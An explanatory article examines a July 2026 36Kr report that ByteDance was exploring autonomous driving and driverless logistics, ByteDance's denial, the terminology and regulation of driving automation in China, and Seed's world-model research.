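# ByteDance's reported work on driverless logistics and its denial of a smart driving business

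## The companies and terms in the story

On 13 July 2026, the Chinese business news outlet 36Kr reported that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was exploring autonomous driving, with driverless goods transport as one possible use (*字节探索自动驾驶，Seed世界模型团队负责*, 2026). ByteDance replied that it does early research on AI for the physical world but has no plan for a "smart driving" business, according to TechNode's English-language report, *ByteDance denies plans to enter smart driving business* (2026). Comparing the two statements requires knowing which part of ByteDance does what and what the term "smart driving" covers in Chinese.

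### ByteDance, Seed and Volcano Engine

ByteDance is a Beijing company founded in 2012. According to The Information's company profile, *ByteDance*, the company runs some of the world's most popular social media platforms, including TikTok and Douyin, its short-video app for China. It also develops Doubao, a family of large AI models and the assistant that runs on them.

Seed is the unit that does ByteDance's basic research on large AI models. ByteDance set it up in 2023, and 36Kr ranks it among the company's top-level strategic departments. Seed says its fields include language models, speech, vision, world models and AI infrastructure, and that it has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States. It publishes papers and releases models and datasets that outsiders can download. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, it has posted 56 models and 22 datasets,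 including a translation model and a tool that edits images from written instructions. Seed's models are also used in ByteDance's products and support more than 50 applications, including Doubao.

Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business. It rents out computing power and AI services to other companies, and has had a business line for the car industry since 2020. Its president, Tan Dai, has boasted that no other cloud provider gave cars a top-level line sooner. Carmakers use it for algorithm training, in-car assistants and digital marketing, Chen reported for the news site Jiemian in *ByteDance denies car-making plans, underscores AI services role for automakers*. Algorithm training comes close to the subject of the July report. A carmaker that develops its own driving system must train it on huge amounts of road footage, and Volcano Engine supplies the platform, but the driving system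 belongs to the carmaker. In July 2025, a Volcano Engine representative said the company provided training platforms to many car clients and had no smart driving plans of its own, as The Paper (澎湃新闻) recalled a year later in *字节跳动否认进军自动驾驶* (2026).

Seed is a research unit, so its researchers can build a model that predicts traffic, test it, and publish or drop it without affecting customers. A business line has to sign contracts and support what it sells. If it sold driving systems, it would also need regulators' approval and have to deal with the consequences of crashes. 36Kr's sources said that Seed's world model team was responsible for the project, and that the driverless logistics business belonged to Volcano Engine's car line. ByteDance acknowledged the research but denied having a smart driving business. Both statements can be true if the company has not yet decided to sell the results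 of the research.

### The levels of driving automation

Engineers usually classify driving systems by how much of the driving they do, on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale is based on the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and noticing and reacting to what happens on the road. This doesn't include choosing the destination. The names in the table come from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

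| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who responds if the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver; the system helps with steering or with speed | The driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The driver; the system helps with steering and with speed | The driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, within set conditions | A person who stands ready to take over |
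| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within set conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a vehicle can be driven | The system |

In a summary chart, SAE (2021) gives the example of a level 2 car that stays in the middle of its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead at the same time. SAE says the human is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Pilot Pro, from the phone and car maker Xiaomi, is a level 2 product.

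The chart's example of level 4 is a local driverless taxi. It is local because a level 4 system works only under the conditions it was designed for, such as certain districts or weather. When it reaches the limit of those conditions, or a sensor fails, it must bring the vehicle to a safe state even if nobody answers its request for help. Self-driving taxis already operate commercially in China. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026) shows one in commercial service in the summer of 2025. By the end of that year, the city had opened 3,173 roads for autonomous driving tests, in an area covering about a third of its territory.

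An SAE level applies to the driving feature in use, not to the whole car. The same car might follow a motorway at level 2 and park itself at level 4, and SAE would rate each trip by whichever feature was on. A carmaker's claim to have "a level 4 car" is therefore incomplete unless the carmaker also says what the car can do at level 4 and where.

### What "smart driving" covers in Chinese

Chinese has three competing terms in this field. *Zidong jiashi* means autonomous driving, and *fuzhu jiashi* means assisted driving. ByteDance used the third, *zhineng jiashi*, often shortened to *zhijia*, in its reply. English-language media usually translate it as "smart driving" and sometimes as "intelligent driving".

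Official documents define the range of the first two terms. China's national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), took effect in March 2022 and closely follows the SAE scale. It classes levels 0 to 2 as driver assistance and levels 3 to 5 as autonomous driving, as CnEVPost's *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022) explained. The Chinese standard includes functions such as emergency braking at level 0, whereas SAE excludes them from driving automation because they intervene only for a moment.

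Chinese lawmakers are now making the same distinction between autonomous vehicles and driver assistance. In August 2026 the national legislature took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). The draft defines an autonomous vehicle as a motor vehicle that performs the entire dynamic driving task in the driver's place within its design conditions. A driver-assistance function helps with part of the task. This wording comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that links to the official texts and still listed the bill as a draft in late November 2026.

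Drivers remain responsible for the car when they use assisted driving. China's top court confirmed this in a ruling that cited a man who had relied on the technology while drunk and asleep at the wheel, according to AFP's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). Under the draft law, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for a traffic violation that occurs while an autonomous function is active, so a company that moves from level 2 to level 3 would take on responsibility that its customers used to have.

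"Smart driving" does not correspond to a fixed level. None of the six levels has that name, and neither of the draft law's two definitions uses it. The same Chinese term, translated as "intelligent driving", appears in the titles of two 2023 national standards on data formats for road maps, but those titles don't tie it to a level.

In everyday use, "smart driving" has mostly meant level 2. Li (2025), in *Stricter controls imposed on marketing of smart driving cars*, applied the term to Xiaomi Pilot when describing a fatal crash in Anhui province in March 2025, in which the car had been travelling at 116 kilometres an hour with the system on. The following month, the industry ministry told nearly 60 representatives of carmakers to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver-assistance features, as Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms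 from vehicle ads* (2025) reported. Xiaomi renamed Pilot Pro "Xiaomi Assisted Driving Pro". NIO, XPeng and Li Auto also dropped mentions of autonomous driving, though Carz (2025) noted that every system then on sale was still at level 2. The ban is good evidence that the term was ambiguous, because officials would hardly have needed it if buyers had understood "smart driving" to mean a system they must watch at all times.

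The broad sense of "smart driving" is still used outside advertising. In July 2026, TechNode used the term in a headline and wrote in the first sentence that ByteDance had denied plans to enter "the autonomous driving sector", as if the two terms meant the same thing. Commercial documents can also use "autonomous driving" loosely. A glossary in a draft listing document on HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange, defines it as technology that lets a vehicle perceive its surroundings and navigate with little or no human intervention. Because it allows for "little" intervention, this definition would include some systems that the national standard counts as assistance. It is safest to assume that "assisted driving" stops at level 2, "autonomous driving" starts at level 3 when used carefully, and "smart driving" may cover the whole range.

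### World models, physical AI and the other terms

A world model is an AI model that predicts how a scene will change, given what it has observed and what action someone takes. For example, if a van's camera shows the door of a parked car starting to open, a world model could generate the next few seconds twice, once with the van braking and once with it continuing. Developers can use such simulated scenes to train the software that controls robots or self-driving cars, as The Information noted in an article on ByteDance's project. But video games and virtual reality are more obvious uses, so work on world models is, by itself, weak evidence of an interest in cars.

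Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, as a warehouse robot does when it stacks boxes. In ordinary English use, embodied AI is a narrower term for AI that controls a body, usually a robot's. One example is Optimus, the humanoid robot from the carmaker Tesla. Chinese writers separate the two terms less clearly. In a single passage, 36Kr names autonomous driving and embodied AI as the two fields where physical AI will arrive first, then calls autonomous driving one of the earliest forms of embodied AI, which treats a self-driving car as a kind of robot. This matters for ByteDance's reply because a company that admits to research in physical AI is admitting to work in a field that many in the Chinese industry take to include driving.

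The smart cockpit is the set of systems that serve the people inside a car, such as the screens, voice assistant, music and navigation, and it does not control the driving. One example is in the AIVA ME7, a car that the manufacturer Seres planned to launch in 2026 with Volcano Engine's help. Its cockpit runs on Doubao, the ByteDance model that responds when passengers talk to the car, while the AIVA brand works with a different company, DeepRoute.ai, on assisted driving. Some in the industry think this split is a poor arrangement, and one person told 36Kr that a car can hardly feel intelligent as a whole while its cockpit and driving systems remain separate.

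Unmanned logistics means moving goods in vehicles with no driver on board. A photograph published with BCCCI's *Autonomous vehicles working in public service sector set to surge* shows such vehicles working at a transfer centre in Nantong, a city near Shanghai. Small electric vans that carry parcels over short distances get most of the attention, but the term can also cover heavy lorries. The HKEX glossary describes a convoy in which a safety driver sits in the first vehicle and several others follow on their own, so only the following vehicles are unmanned.

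### Where a driverless delivery van belongs

A van's level on the engineers' scale depends on who does the driving. A van with nobody in it may still have a human driver, because the Standardization Administration of China counts a person who controls a vehicle in real time from somewhere else as a "remote driver". The van is at level 4 if its own system does all the driving within set conditions and can reach a safe state without help. The port city of Yantai has written rules, in effect since May 2026, for low-speed driverless vehicles of level 4 and above, including delivery vehicles.

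Regulators have been slower to call these machines cars. Many use the label "functional driverless vehicle", which Dongguan Municipal Government's draft rules, *东莞市功能型无人车道路测试与商业应用工作管理办法*, define as a low-speed electric vehicle with an automated driving system and no driver, for jobs such as delivery, street cleaning and security patrols. Hangzhou Municipal Government's draft guide, *杭州市功能型无人车管理运行指南（1.0版）*, uses "equipment" instead of "vehicle" in its definition, which covers wheeled machines without a driver's cabin. In Beijing, the classification depends on the document. Beijing Municipal Government's trial rules for delivery vehicles, *北京市无人配送车道路测试与商业示范管理办法（试行）*, manage them like non-motor vehicles and restrict them to bicycle lanes at no more than 15 kilometres an hour. A draft test standard from the city's market regulator, 北京市市场监督管理局's *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第2部分*, classifies the same machines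 as "intelligent connected vehicles", the official term for cars with networked and automated functions.

National rules leave a similar gap. The draft traffic law leaves functional driverless vehicles to separate measures, which government departments would still have to write. China's first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, due to take effect in July 2027, applies to motor vehicles in the official categories for carrying passengers and goods. It would normally cover a driverless lorry, but probably not a small delivery cart that a city manages like a bicycle.

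ByteDance's one-sentence reply did not define "smart driving". In one common sense, the term means driving systems for passenger cars, so a firm that sold none could run thousands of driverless vans and still have no smart driving business. If ByteDance meant the term this way, it ruled out competing with companies like DeepRoute.ai for carmakers' orders but left driverless logistics open. In a wider sense, the term also includes driverless vans, and the denial would rule out both.

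## The report of 13 July 2026 and ByteDance's reply

36Kr's article reported several claims from different people, and ByteDance answered them all with one sentence. Some of the claims could be true alongside that reply whatever ByteDance meant by "smart driving", but whether the rest could be depends on how broadly the company was using the term.

### 36Kr's claims and their sources

"Several industry people" told 36Kr reporter Fan Shuqi that ByteDance was exploring an entry into autonomous driving. Fan also wrote that Seed's world model team, led by Zhou Chang, was in charge of the project. She gave no separate source for this, so it presumably came from the same people.

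The logistics claim came from a different source, and it is unclear from the Chinese wording whether that was one person or several. According to this source, the uses ByteDance had in mind included unmanned logistics, and this business belonged to Volcano Engine's car line. In 36Kr's report, the source didn't say what ByteDance would do in logistics. It might run its own vans, build the system that drives them, or rent computing power to companies that do both. The last would be a small step from what Volcano Engine already sells to carmakers.

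People "close to ByteDance" said that a ByteDance team had discussed business with some leading autonomous driving teams, and that the project was in early preparation. They also said that ByteDance had approached many leading specialists in assisted or autonomous driving, and that some of them planned to join. The Chinese word for these approaches, *yaoyue*, means "invitation" and could refer to a recruiter's first call or a formal offer, so the usual English translation, "job offers", is slightly too strong.

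These sources were all anonymous, and 36Kr did not describe any of them as working on the project. "Industry people" might be employees of a supplier or competitor who had heard that ByteDance was recruiting. Several sources agreed on the central claim, which is a reasonable basis for a news story. The logistics claim has the least support. 36Kr gave no headcount, budget, vehicle, test site or start date, so even if every claim is accurate, the project had not gone beyond preparation and recruitment.

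Much of the article is 36Kr's own analysis. 36Kr wrote that ByteDance, already in the car's cockpit through Doubao, was now moving into assisted driving. This is easy to mistake for reporting, but 36Kr cited no source for it, and none of its sources described a product for passenger cars.

### ByteDance's answer and when it came

36Kr asked ByteDance to verify the claims. ByteDance replied, in close translation, that it had "a lot of early research and exploration" in frontier work on large models, "including the field of physical AI", but "no plan to do a smart driving business".

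This reply was part of 36Kr's original story. The news portal ifeng posted a copy at 15:36 on 13 July, with ByteDance's reply straight after the claims. That page could have been edited later, but a brief on the technology site DoNews, timed at 15:44, already contains a garbled version of the same reply. ByteDance therefore almost certainly replied before the story came out.

Many readers saw 36Kr's claims and ByteDance's reply separately. At 16:38 the technology news site TMTPost summarised the claims without the reply. Fourteen minutes later it ran the denial as a new item, crediting China Star Market, a financial news outlet. Anyone following the headlines would have concluded that ByteDance rushed to deny the story after it broke. The timing is not evidence that the company backed down under pressure.

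China Star Market had asked ByteDance directly about the story, and its reporter Wang Nai received the same sentence, with "AI" added before "large models". ByteDance also gave this version to ifeng's technology desk and The Paper, so it was evidently handing out a prepared statement. None of these outlets printed an answer to a follow-up question, such as whether "smart driving" included delivery vans.

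### Which claims the reply contradicts

ByteDance did not mention logistics, recruitment, the talks with driving teams, Seed or Volcano Engine in its reply. Nor did it call the report false, although in January 2026 it had told The Paper that a rumour about car-making was untrue. ByteDance's silence on a claim doesn't confirm it, because companies often answer a list of questions with one general sentence, and a press office has little reason to discuss recruitment.

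The answer depends partly on the word *yewu*, translated here as "business". In the narrow sense, it means a commercial operation with products and customers, but Chinese companies also use it for any organised area of work. 36Kr used it this way in the same article, writing that Seed's "visual generation *yewu*" had come under Zhou Chang the year before. That phrase refers to the part of a research unit that works on generating images and video with AI.

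ByteDance's job advertisements give a better idea of how the company uses the term. On 14 July a reporter for the National Business Daily searched ByteDance's recruitment site and found several driving-related posts still open (Liu, 2026, *字节否认布局智能驾驶，但智驾岗位仍在招聘，物理AI成大厂新战场*). ByteDance was looking for an expert in evaluating smart driving systems in simulation, an algorithm engineer for its "autonomous driving cloud", and a product manager for large models in smart driving. The product manager would work out how to use large models in developing autonomous driving and how to make money from them.

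These advertisements are weak evidence for the project 36Kr described, though they appear to contradict the denial. They fit Volcano Engine's existing business. Its autonomous driving cloud stores and labels road data and provides tools for training and simulation, according to *字节再造“百度 Apollo”* (2026), an essay that the business site Huxiu reposted from a WeChat account. A company that sells such tools needs people who understand driving systems, as well as the senior car-industry sales manager ByteDance was also seeking.

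They do show that ByteDance can have a product manager for "smart driving" and still say it has no smart driving business. If the company was being consistent, it doesn't count selling tools to developers of driving systems as a smart driving business. It denied a plan to supply or operate driving systems itself. The table uses "business" in this sense and compares each claim with the narrow and broad meanings of "smart driving".

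| 36Kr's claim | Source | If "smart driving" means systems for passenger cars | If it also includes delivery vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance is exploring an entry into autonomous driving | Several industry people | Compatible with the reply | Compatible if ByteDance has not yet decided to enter |
| Zhou Chang's team is in charge | Apparently the same people | Compatible | Compatible |
| Possible uses include unmanned logistics, under Volcano Engine's car line | Another source | Compatible | Contradicted, unless ByteDance would only sell tools |
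| A ByteDance team held talks with leading driving teams | People close to ByteDance | Compatible | Compatible |
| The project is in early preparation | People close to ByteDance | Compatible | Compatible only if the project is research |
| ByteDance approached driving specialists | People close to ByteDance | Compatible | Compatible |

Even in the narrow sense, the reply contradicts 36Kr's own remark that ByteDance was moving into assisted driving, which is a passenger-car product.

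The broad sense seems more likely. 36Kr asked ByteDance about "the above news", which included logistics, and China Star Market's short item mentions no other use. If ByteDance were planning a van business, replying that it had "no plan to do a smart driving business" would be relying on a technicality. But ByteDance sent the same reply to everyone, so it didn't write it with China Star Market's summary in mind. It also could easily have named logistics if it had wanted to rule it out.

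The word "plan" is also open to interpretation. 36Kr's source said that ByteDance "intended" to work in unmanned logistics. A team may want to do something long before management approves it, and until then a spokesperson can truthfully say that the company has no plan. "Smart driving" and "business" can also both be read in their broadest senses. ByteDance would then be denying any organised work on driving, and its physical AI research would have to be about other things, such as robots. That would contradict most of 36Kr's story, but it would be a very indirect way for the company to do so.

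The talks and the approaches to specialists are compatible with almost any reading of ByteDance's denial. Both are past events, and a company can talk to driving firms, interview their engineers and still decide against entering the business.

### How the story changed in retelling

36Kr was the only outlet with its own sources for the project. Three others got the reply directly from ByteDance. The rest relied on earlier coverage. They include the financial outlet Yicai, its English-language service Yicai Global (2026), and the American car site InsideEVs, which published Stumpf's *The Company Behind TikTok Could Get Into The Autonomous Car Race*.

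| Outlet | Where it got the claims | Where it got the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 36Kr | Its own anonymous sources | ByteDance |
| China Star Market | Unnamed media | ByteDance |
| ifeng Tech | Unnamed media | ByteDance |
| The Paper | "Rumours" | ByteDance |
| Yicai | 36Kr | 36Kr |
| TMTPost | 36Kr | China Star Market |
| TechNode | Chinese media reports | IT Home and China Star Market |
| Yicai Global | "A media report" | 36Kr |
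| Stumpf | 36Kr | 36Kr |

These outlets' attributions make the story look better supported than it was. The Paper attributed the claims to rumour but repeated several of 36Kr's sentences almost word for word, including one that begins "it is understood". TechNode cited "Chinese media reports", in the plural. Yicai Global attributed the denial to 36Kr and the claims to "a media report", although 36Kr had published both.

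Most of the short items also left out the claims about talks and recruitment, which the denial doesn't address. Yicai quoted the reply accurately but omitted these claims, and so did China Star Market, ifeng Tech, The Paper, TechNode and Yicai Global. Their readers saw only the logistics claim next to the denial.

Later reports strengthened the logistics claim. 36Kr's source had called logistics one of the possible uses. TechNode, citing the Chinese site IT Home, wrote that ByteDance was exploring driving technology "for unmanned logistics" through Seed's world model team. This combined two claims that 36Kr had got from different sources, and gave the impression that Seed's researchers were working on delivery vans. TechNode's second item called driverless logistics "a particular focus". By 15 July, NetEase Tech's *物理AI，让自动驾驶迎来了“第二春”* (2026) was calling logistics the "first stop" and describing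 a plan for ByteDance to put a fleet of vans on the road and use their data to improve its world model and then its robots. NetEase Tech cited no source for this plan, so it is best treated as the writer's guess.

Stumpf attributed the logistics detail to "one source", which most other reports left out. But his headline put ByteDance in an "autonomous car race", and he compared it with Waymo and Baidu's robotaxis, which carry passengers. He also wrote that 36Kr's sources had "confirmed" the exploration, though 36Kr had written only that it "learned" of it from them.

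ByteDance's reply changed even more in the early DoNews brief, which carries a notice that an AI model wrote it. The brief reported that ByteDance had "not yet set up" a smart driving business, using the Chinese term *lixiang*, which refers to the formal approval of a project. "Not yet" suggests that approval may follow, but ByteDance had said nothing about the future. The wording was a plausible guess at what ByteDance meant, but the brief presented it as the company's own statement. At 16:56, just over an hour later, DoNews writer Yang Liang published a second brief that quoted the reply correctly.

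The English versions, by contrast, broadened the denial. TechNode extended it to the whole "autonomous driving sector", and Yicai Global wrote that ByteDance had denied the media report itself. Stumpf wrote that the company was "quick to shoot down the rumors", but he then quoted the statement accurately, including its admission of research in physical AI.

Commentators in China were more inclined to read the reply as a confirmation. NetEase Tech took it to mean that the work was under way but that investors should not yet value ByteDance as if it were Waymo. Huxiu's essay paraphrased ByteDance as saying that physical AI was an early research direction at Seed, though ByteDance had not mentioned Seed in its statement. Adding the name makes the reply seem to confirm 36Kr's claim about which unit was in charge, a claim that rests on 36Kr's sources alone.

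### Later news of the project

On 25 August 2026, 36Kr's account on ifeng republished the July article with small edits under the same headline. The new version still describes the project as "currently" in early preparation. 36Kr corrected a misprint in Volcano Engine's name, replaced two quotations from Elon Musk about Tesla's driving data with a general statement, and added the missing "AI" to ByteDance's reply. It named no new source and gave no sign that it had contacted ByteDance again.

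36Kr reposted its claims about the project unchanged six weeks after the denial. This suggests it saw no need to withdraw them, though a routine repost is weak evidence that anyone had rechecked them.

News searches in Chinese and English from 1 September 2026 onwards found no newer report on the project and no further statement from ByteDance. Huxiu's essay proposed three signs that would show ByteDance was serious: hiring for core driving posts, tests on real roads, and carmakers agreeing to share driving data. In July ByteDance had no publicly known test fleet. The posts Liu found were mostly suited to selling cloud services, so they hardly meet the first condition.

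ByteDance may still be working on the project despite the lack of news, because a research team can work for years without announcing anything. The lack of news is stronger evidence against a van fleet, since driverless vans on public roads are hard to hide when cities regulate them and passers-by can photograph them.

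## ByteDance's world model research

No new information about the driving project has become public since July. Seed, the team that 36Kr said was running it, has published models that generate video, recover the shape of a scene from photographs, build 3D objects and control robot arms, but none that drives a car. The most ambitious model the team is reported to be building is meant for virtual reality headsets.

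### Zhou Chang and his groups

Zhou Chang joined ByteDance in 2024 from Alibaba, where he was a key executive behind the Qwen family of AI models, according to The Information. He worked on world models from the start, but ByteDance's managers were in no hurry. They thought neither the technical route nor the commercial use was clear, and they wanted to get video generation right first. This account comes from *“世界”等待张一鸣* (2026), a column by the Chinese technology commentary outlet Zimubang that draws on earlier press reports.

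In 2025 ByteDance set up two small groups to work on VLA models, which take in images and text and output actions. Li Hang, the head of ByteDance's AI Lab, led one, which trained its models mostly on simulated data. Wang Wenqian, a researcher at Seed, led the other, which used real-world data. After the Chinese New Year holiday in 2026, Seed merged the two groups under Zhou. It also created a 3D simulation group led by Fan Haoqi, a former researcher at Meta's FAIR laboratory, who also reports to Zhou.

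On 2 June 2026, DoNews carried a report that Zhou had also taken over Seed Robotics. He was already in charge of visual generation and of multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text. So when 36Kr published its story six weeks later, he led both the work on generating realistic scenes and the work on teaching machines to act in them. A driving project would fit naturally under him, but that does little to confirm 36Kr's claim, because anyone guessing where ByteDance would put such a project would also have named Zhou.

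At Seed, "world model research" can mean either VLA work, which Zimubang describes as aimed at embodied AI, or 3D simulation work, which it describes as aimed at entertainment and games. Only the VLA work is close to driving.

### The goal of matching Genie 3

Early in 2026, Wu Yonghui, who leads ByteDance's AI research, set Seed's staff a target of releasing, by the end of the year, at least one world model that performs as well as Google's Genie 3. According to 36Kr's reporting, as recounted in Zimubang's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* (2026), world models came first among ByteDance's four AI priorities for 2026, ahead of video generation, coding and making money from Doubao. ByteDance set aside tens of millions of yuan for training data covering VLA models, long videos and 3D objects. One data supplier said this was three to four times what other companies spend.

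Genie is a series of models that generate a scene a person can move around in. When the user presses a key to turn left, the model produces the view to the left. Genie 3, from 2025, does this at 24 frames a second and can change the weather or add a character on request. Reports differ on how long its scenes stay consistent. Zimubang says several minutes, while Li Yutong of the National Business Daily, citing what Google disclosed at a games conference in 2026, says about a minute, up from a few seconds in the first version (Li Yutong (2026), in *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型*). Even a minute would be enough for many driving tests, since an event such as a child running into the road lasts only a few seconds.

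An internal evaluation in early 2026 reportedly put Seed's world model about 10% behind the best in the world. It is hard to say how large that gap is without knowing what ByteDance measured, but Wu seems to have thought it was large. A person close to Seed said Wu had repeatedly told internal meetings that the results in world models and embodied AI were below expectations.

If ByteDance matches Genie 3 in December, it will still be behind Google's latest model, Genie 4, which Google released in preview on 28 October 2026. Genie 4 adds sound and lets users trigger events, such as a person appearing at a street corner. Google acknowledges that after a long session or several complicated changes, details in its scenes still shift and objects may not stay where they were.

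### What Seed's published models do

The four models below cover most of what a world model team would need to build. Each handles a different part of the problem.

| Model | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | Text, with up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references | Video with sound, up to 30 seconds at a time |
| Depth Anything 3 | One or more images, or a video | The 3D shape of the scene |
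| Seed3D 2.0 | An image of an object | A 3D model of the object, with its surface textures and materials |
| GR-3 | Camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position | Movements for a two-armed robot |

**Seedance** is the most successful of them. Version 2.5, released on 31 July 2026, raised the limit for a single clip from 15 to 30 seconds, and users can extend a clip in several rounds to make a video lasting minutes. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) describes these limits and features and presents the model as a tool for storytelling, film and advertising.

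Seedance accepts a "clay render", a plain 3D mock-up without colours or textures, to guide where objects are and how they move. A developer of driving systems could lay out a junction, with grey blocks for a lorry and a cyclist, then ask for the same scene at dusk, in rain or in snow. Filming those versions on a real road would take months, and nobody could safely film a version in which the cyclist falls.

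But Seedance outputs only pictures and sound. To learn from a clip, driving software normally also needs a record of what the car was doing, such as its speed, steering angle and braking, along with simultaneous views from several cameras and often distances measured by laser. Seedance clips include none of this. Developers could use the clips to test whether their software recognises a cyclist in snow, but the clips would be of little use for teaching it when to brake.

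There is some evidence that customers use Seedance to train machines as well as to make films. Li Yutong reported that Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, has said embodied AI companies use it to create artificial training data. In December 2026 ifeng's technology desk wrote that its uses had spread to autonomous driving, but named no customer and gave no example (ifeng Tech's *字节跳动发布Seedance Space，AI生成视频从二维走向三维* (2026)). If a carmaker does use it this way, ByteDance is selling a tool to another company that builds the driving system, and selling such tools is already Volcano Engine's business.

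**Depth Anything 3**, from 2025, recovers the shape of a place from pictures of it. For each point in an image, it estimates how far away the surface is and in which direction it lies, and it can do this without being told where the camera stood. Given footage from a car's dashboard camera, such a model could help rebuild the street in three dimensions, so that a simulator could show the same street from the next lane. It might also help a vehicle without laser sensors judge distances. It describes what the camera has seen and makes no predictions, so it cannot tell whether a parked van is about to pull out. By the usual definition, it is not a world model, though a world model could use it.

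**Seed3D 2.0**, released on 23 April 2026, turns a picture of an object into a 3D model. Li Yutong wrote that ByteDance reported the best results to date in shape and surface texture. The objects can be loaded into Isaac Sim, Nvidia's simulator for robots. For driving, Seed3D could supply objects that simulated streets tend to lack, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry, an unusual barrier or a broken cone. The materials it generates determine how a surface reflects light, but to simulate a collision, the developer also needs to know the object's weight and how it slides, which are hard to infer from a picture. Seed3D also doesn't model how other road users behave, which is the harder problem.

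**GR-3** is a VLA model with 4 billion parameters that Seed described in a technical report in July 2025. It controls a wheeled, two-armed robot that clears tables and hangs up clothes on request. Seed trained it on recordings of people operating the robot and on ordinary images and text, and showed that it could pick up objects that weren't in the robot data. People can also teach it to handle new objects by demonstrating the hand movements while wearing a virtual reality headset.

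GR-3 is the closest of the four to a driving system in how it works. Like GR-3, a VLA model for a car takes in camera images and outputs actions, but those actions are steering and braking rather than arm movements. ByteDance could carry over its experience of building such a model. The model itself would be of little use, because a robot can pick up a shirt it has dropped, while a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second and seldom has a chance to correct a mistake.

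ByteDance also has a stake in robotics outside Seed. It led a 1 billion yuan funding round in 自变量机器人, a Chinese company that builds embodied AI. Robotics is therefore a well-supported explanation for ByteDance's statement in July that it does research in physical AI, so the statement does not necessarily imply work on cars.

### From a video generator to a world that responds

Seedance and Genie both produce moving pictures, but a video generator like Seedance gets its instructions at the start and can work on the whole clip together, which keeps the first second consistent with the last. Genie has to generate its scenes a moment at a time because each moment depends on what the user does. Later frames build on any small mistake, which is one reason scenes drift over time.

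Turning one into the other therefore takes more than speed, because the model must also learn what difference an action makes. Most video on the internet doesn't record actions. A clip of a car slowing down doesn't show how hard the driver pressed the pedal. Google's first Genie, in 2024, got round this by learning to infer from unlabelled video what action could explain the change between frames. That works well enough for walking around a fantasy landscape, but a model for driving must accurately predict how the results of braking gently and braking hard differ. The surest way to learn this is from vehicles that log their controls.

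The model also has to keep track of things it isn't showing. The technology site QbitAI gives the example of a cup pushed off a table. Current video models can keep the cup looking the same throughout a clip, but the model must also track where the cup is and predict that it will fall. The same problem would arise on a road when a cyclist disappears behind a bus. A simulator in which the cyclist never reappears would teach a driving system to disregard cyclists it can't see.

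People disagree about how well placed ByteDance is to develop world models. Tan Dai has argued that video generation is a very effective route to them, since it needs few assumptions about the data and a model can learn from the huge amount of existing video. ByteDance owns Douyin, so it has more video than almost anyone. Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist whom Li Yutong interviewed, agreed that the video was valuable but said that ByteDance lacks data on physical interaction and has a relatively weak base in physics simulation. Tan's argument seems stronger for entertainment, where users mainly want a scene that looks right and reacts. Guo's objection matters more for driving, because Douyin's many dashcam clips lack the pedal positions that a company with a fleet of cars has alongside its video.

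### The real-time model and the October demonstration

On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was preparing a model that generates "spatial video" in real time, and that its founder, Zhang Yiming, was overseeing it himself. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the model builds on Seedance and could come out as early as October, though one source cautioned that the plans might change. Constantin (2026) noted in *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* that a ByteDance spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Two days later Li Yutong wrote that people familiar with the matter had called some of the rumours inaccurate, without specifying which.

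According to Bloomberg's sources, users would be able to create interactive worlds for live streams, short dramas and games, and explore them with headsets from Pico, which ByteDance bought in 2021. The worlds would respond to the wearer's voice and movements. ByteDance's data centres would do the heavy computing, so the headsets could be simpler and cheaper.

The model reportedly produces 20 frames a second with a delay of about 0.05 seconds, or one frame. The frame rate is a little lower than Genie 3's and far below the 90 Hz refresh rate of Pico's newest headset. Zimubang judged it good enough to avoid stuttering but not smooth.

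These numbers are critical for a headset, because people can feel sick when the picture lags behind their head movements, but they hardly matter for training driving software. Simulated time can run as slowly as the computer needs, so each second of traffic could take a minute to generate without affecting what the software learns. Whether the generated traffic is correct matters more, and none of the reported figures measures that. The model would also be unsuitable for steering a van from the cloud, because a vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour travels more than 80 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, and a poor mobile connection would add to the delay.

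The reporting connects the model with vehicles only loosely. ifeng Tech, summarising Bloomberg in Chinese, opened by saying that ByteDance would compete with Meta and Google in applications for robots and autonomous systems. It later said that people in the field consider such models important for robotics, games and self-driving cars. But every use it attributed to ByteDance's own model was in entertainment or headsets.

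The public first saw something like this model in October, on a technology programme staged by Douyin's parent group. The presenter, Tim of the Chinese video studio 影视飓风, typed one sentence to generate a room seen from the height of a tiny person, then used a keyboard and mouse to fly around it on a paper plane. He asked for a spoon and climbed it when it appeared. Finally, he drew a door that opened from the room into space. QbitAI described this as the first appearance of ByteDance's world model and said the company had not yet officially released it.

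If the demonstration was live and unedited, the model could respond to the user's controls and let him add objects while he moved through the scene, which Seedance can't do. But stage demonstrations are chosen to impress, and nobody outside ByteDance could try requests that the model might handle badly. The demonstration also revealed little about the model's grasp of physics, since there is no correct way for a paper plane to carry a tiny passenger. A test relevant to driving would compare the model's predictions with what happened on a real street.

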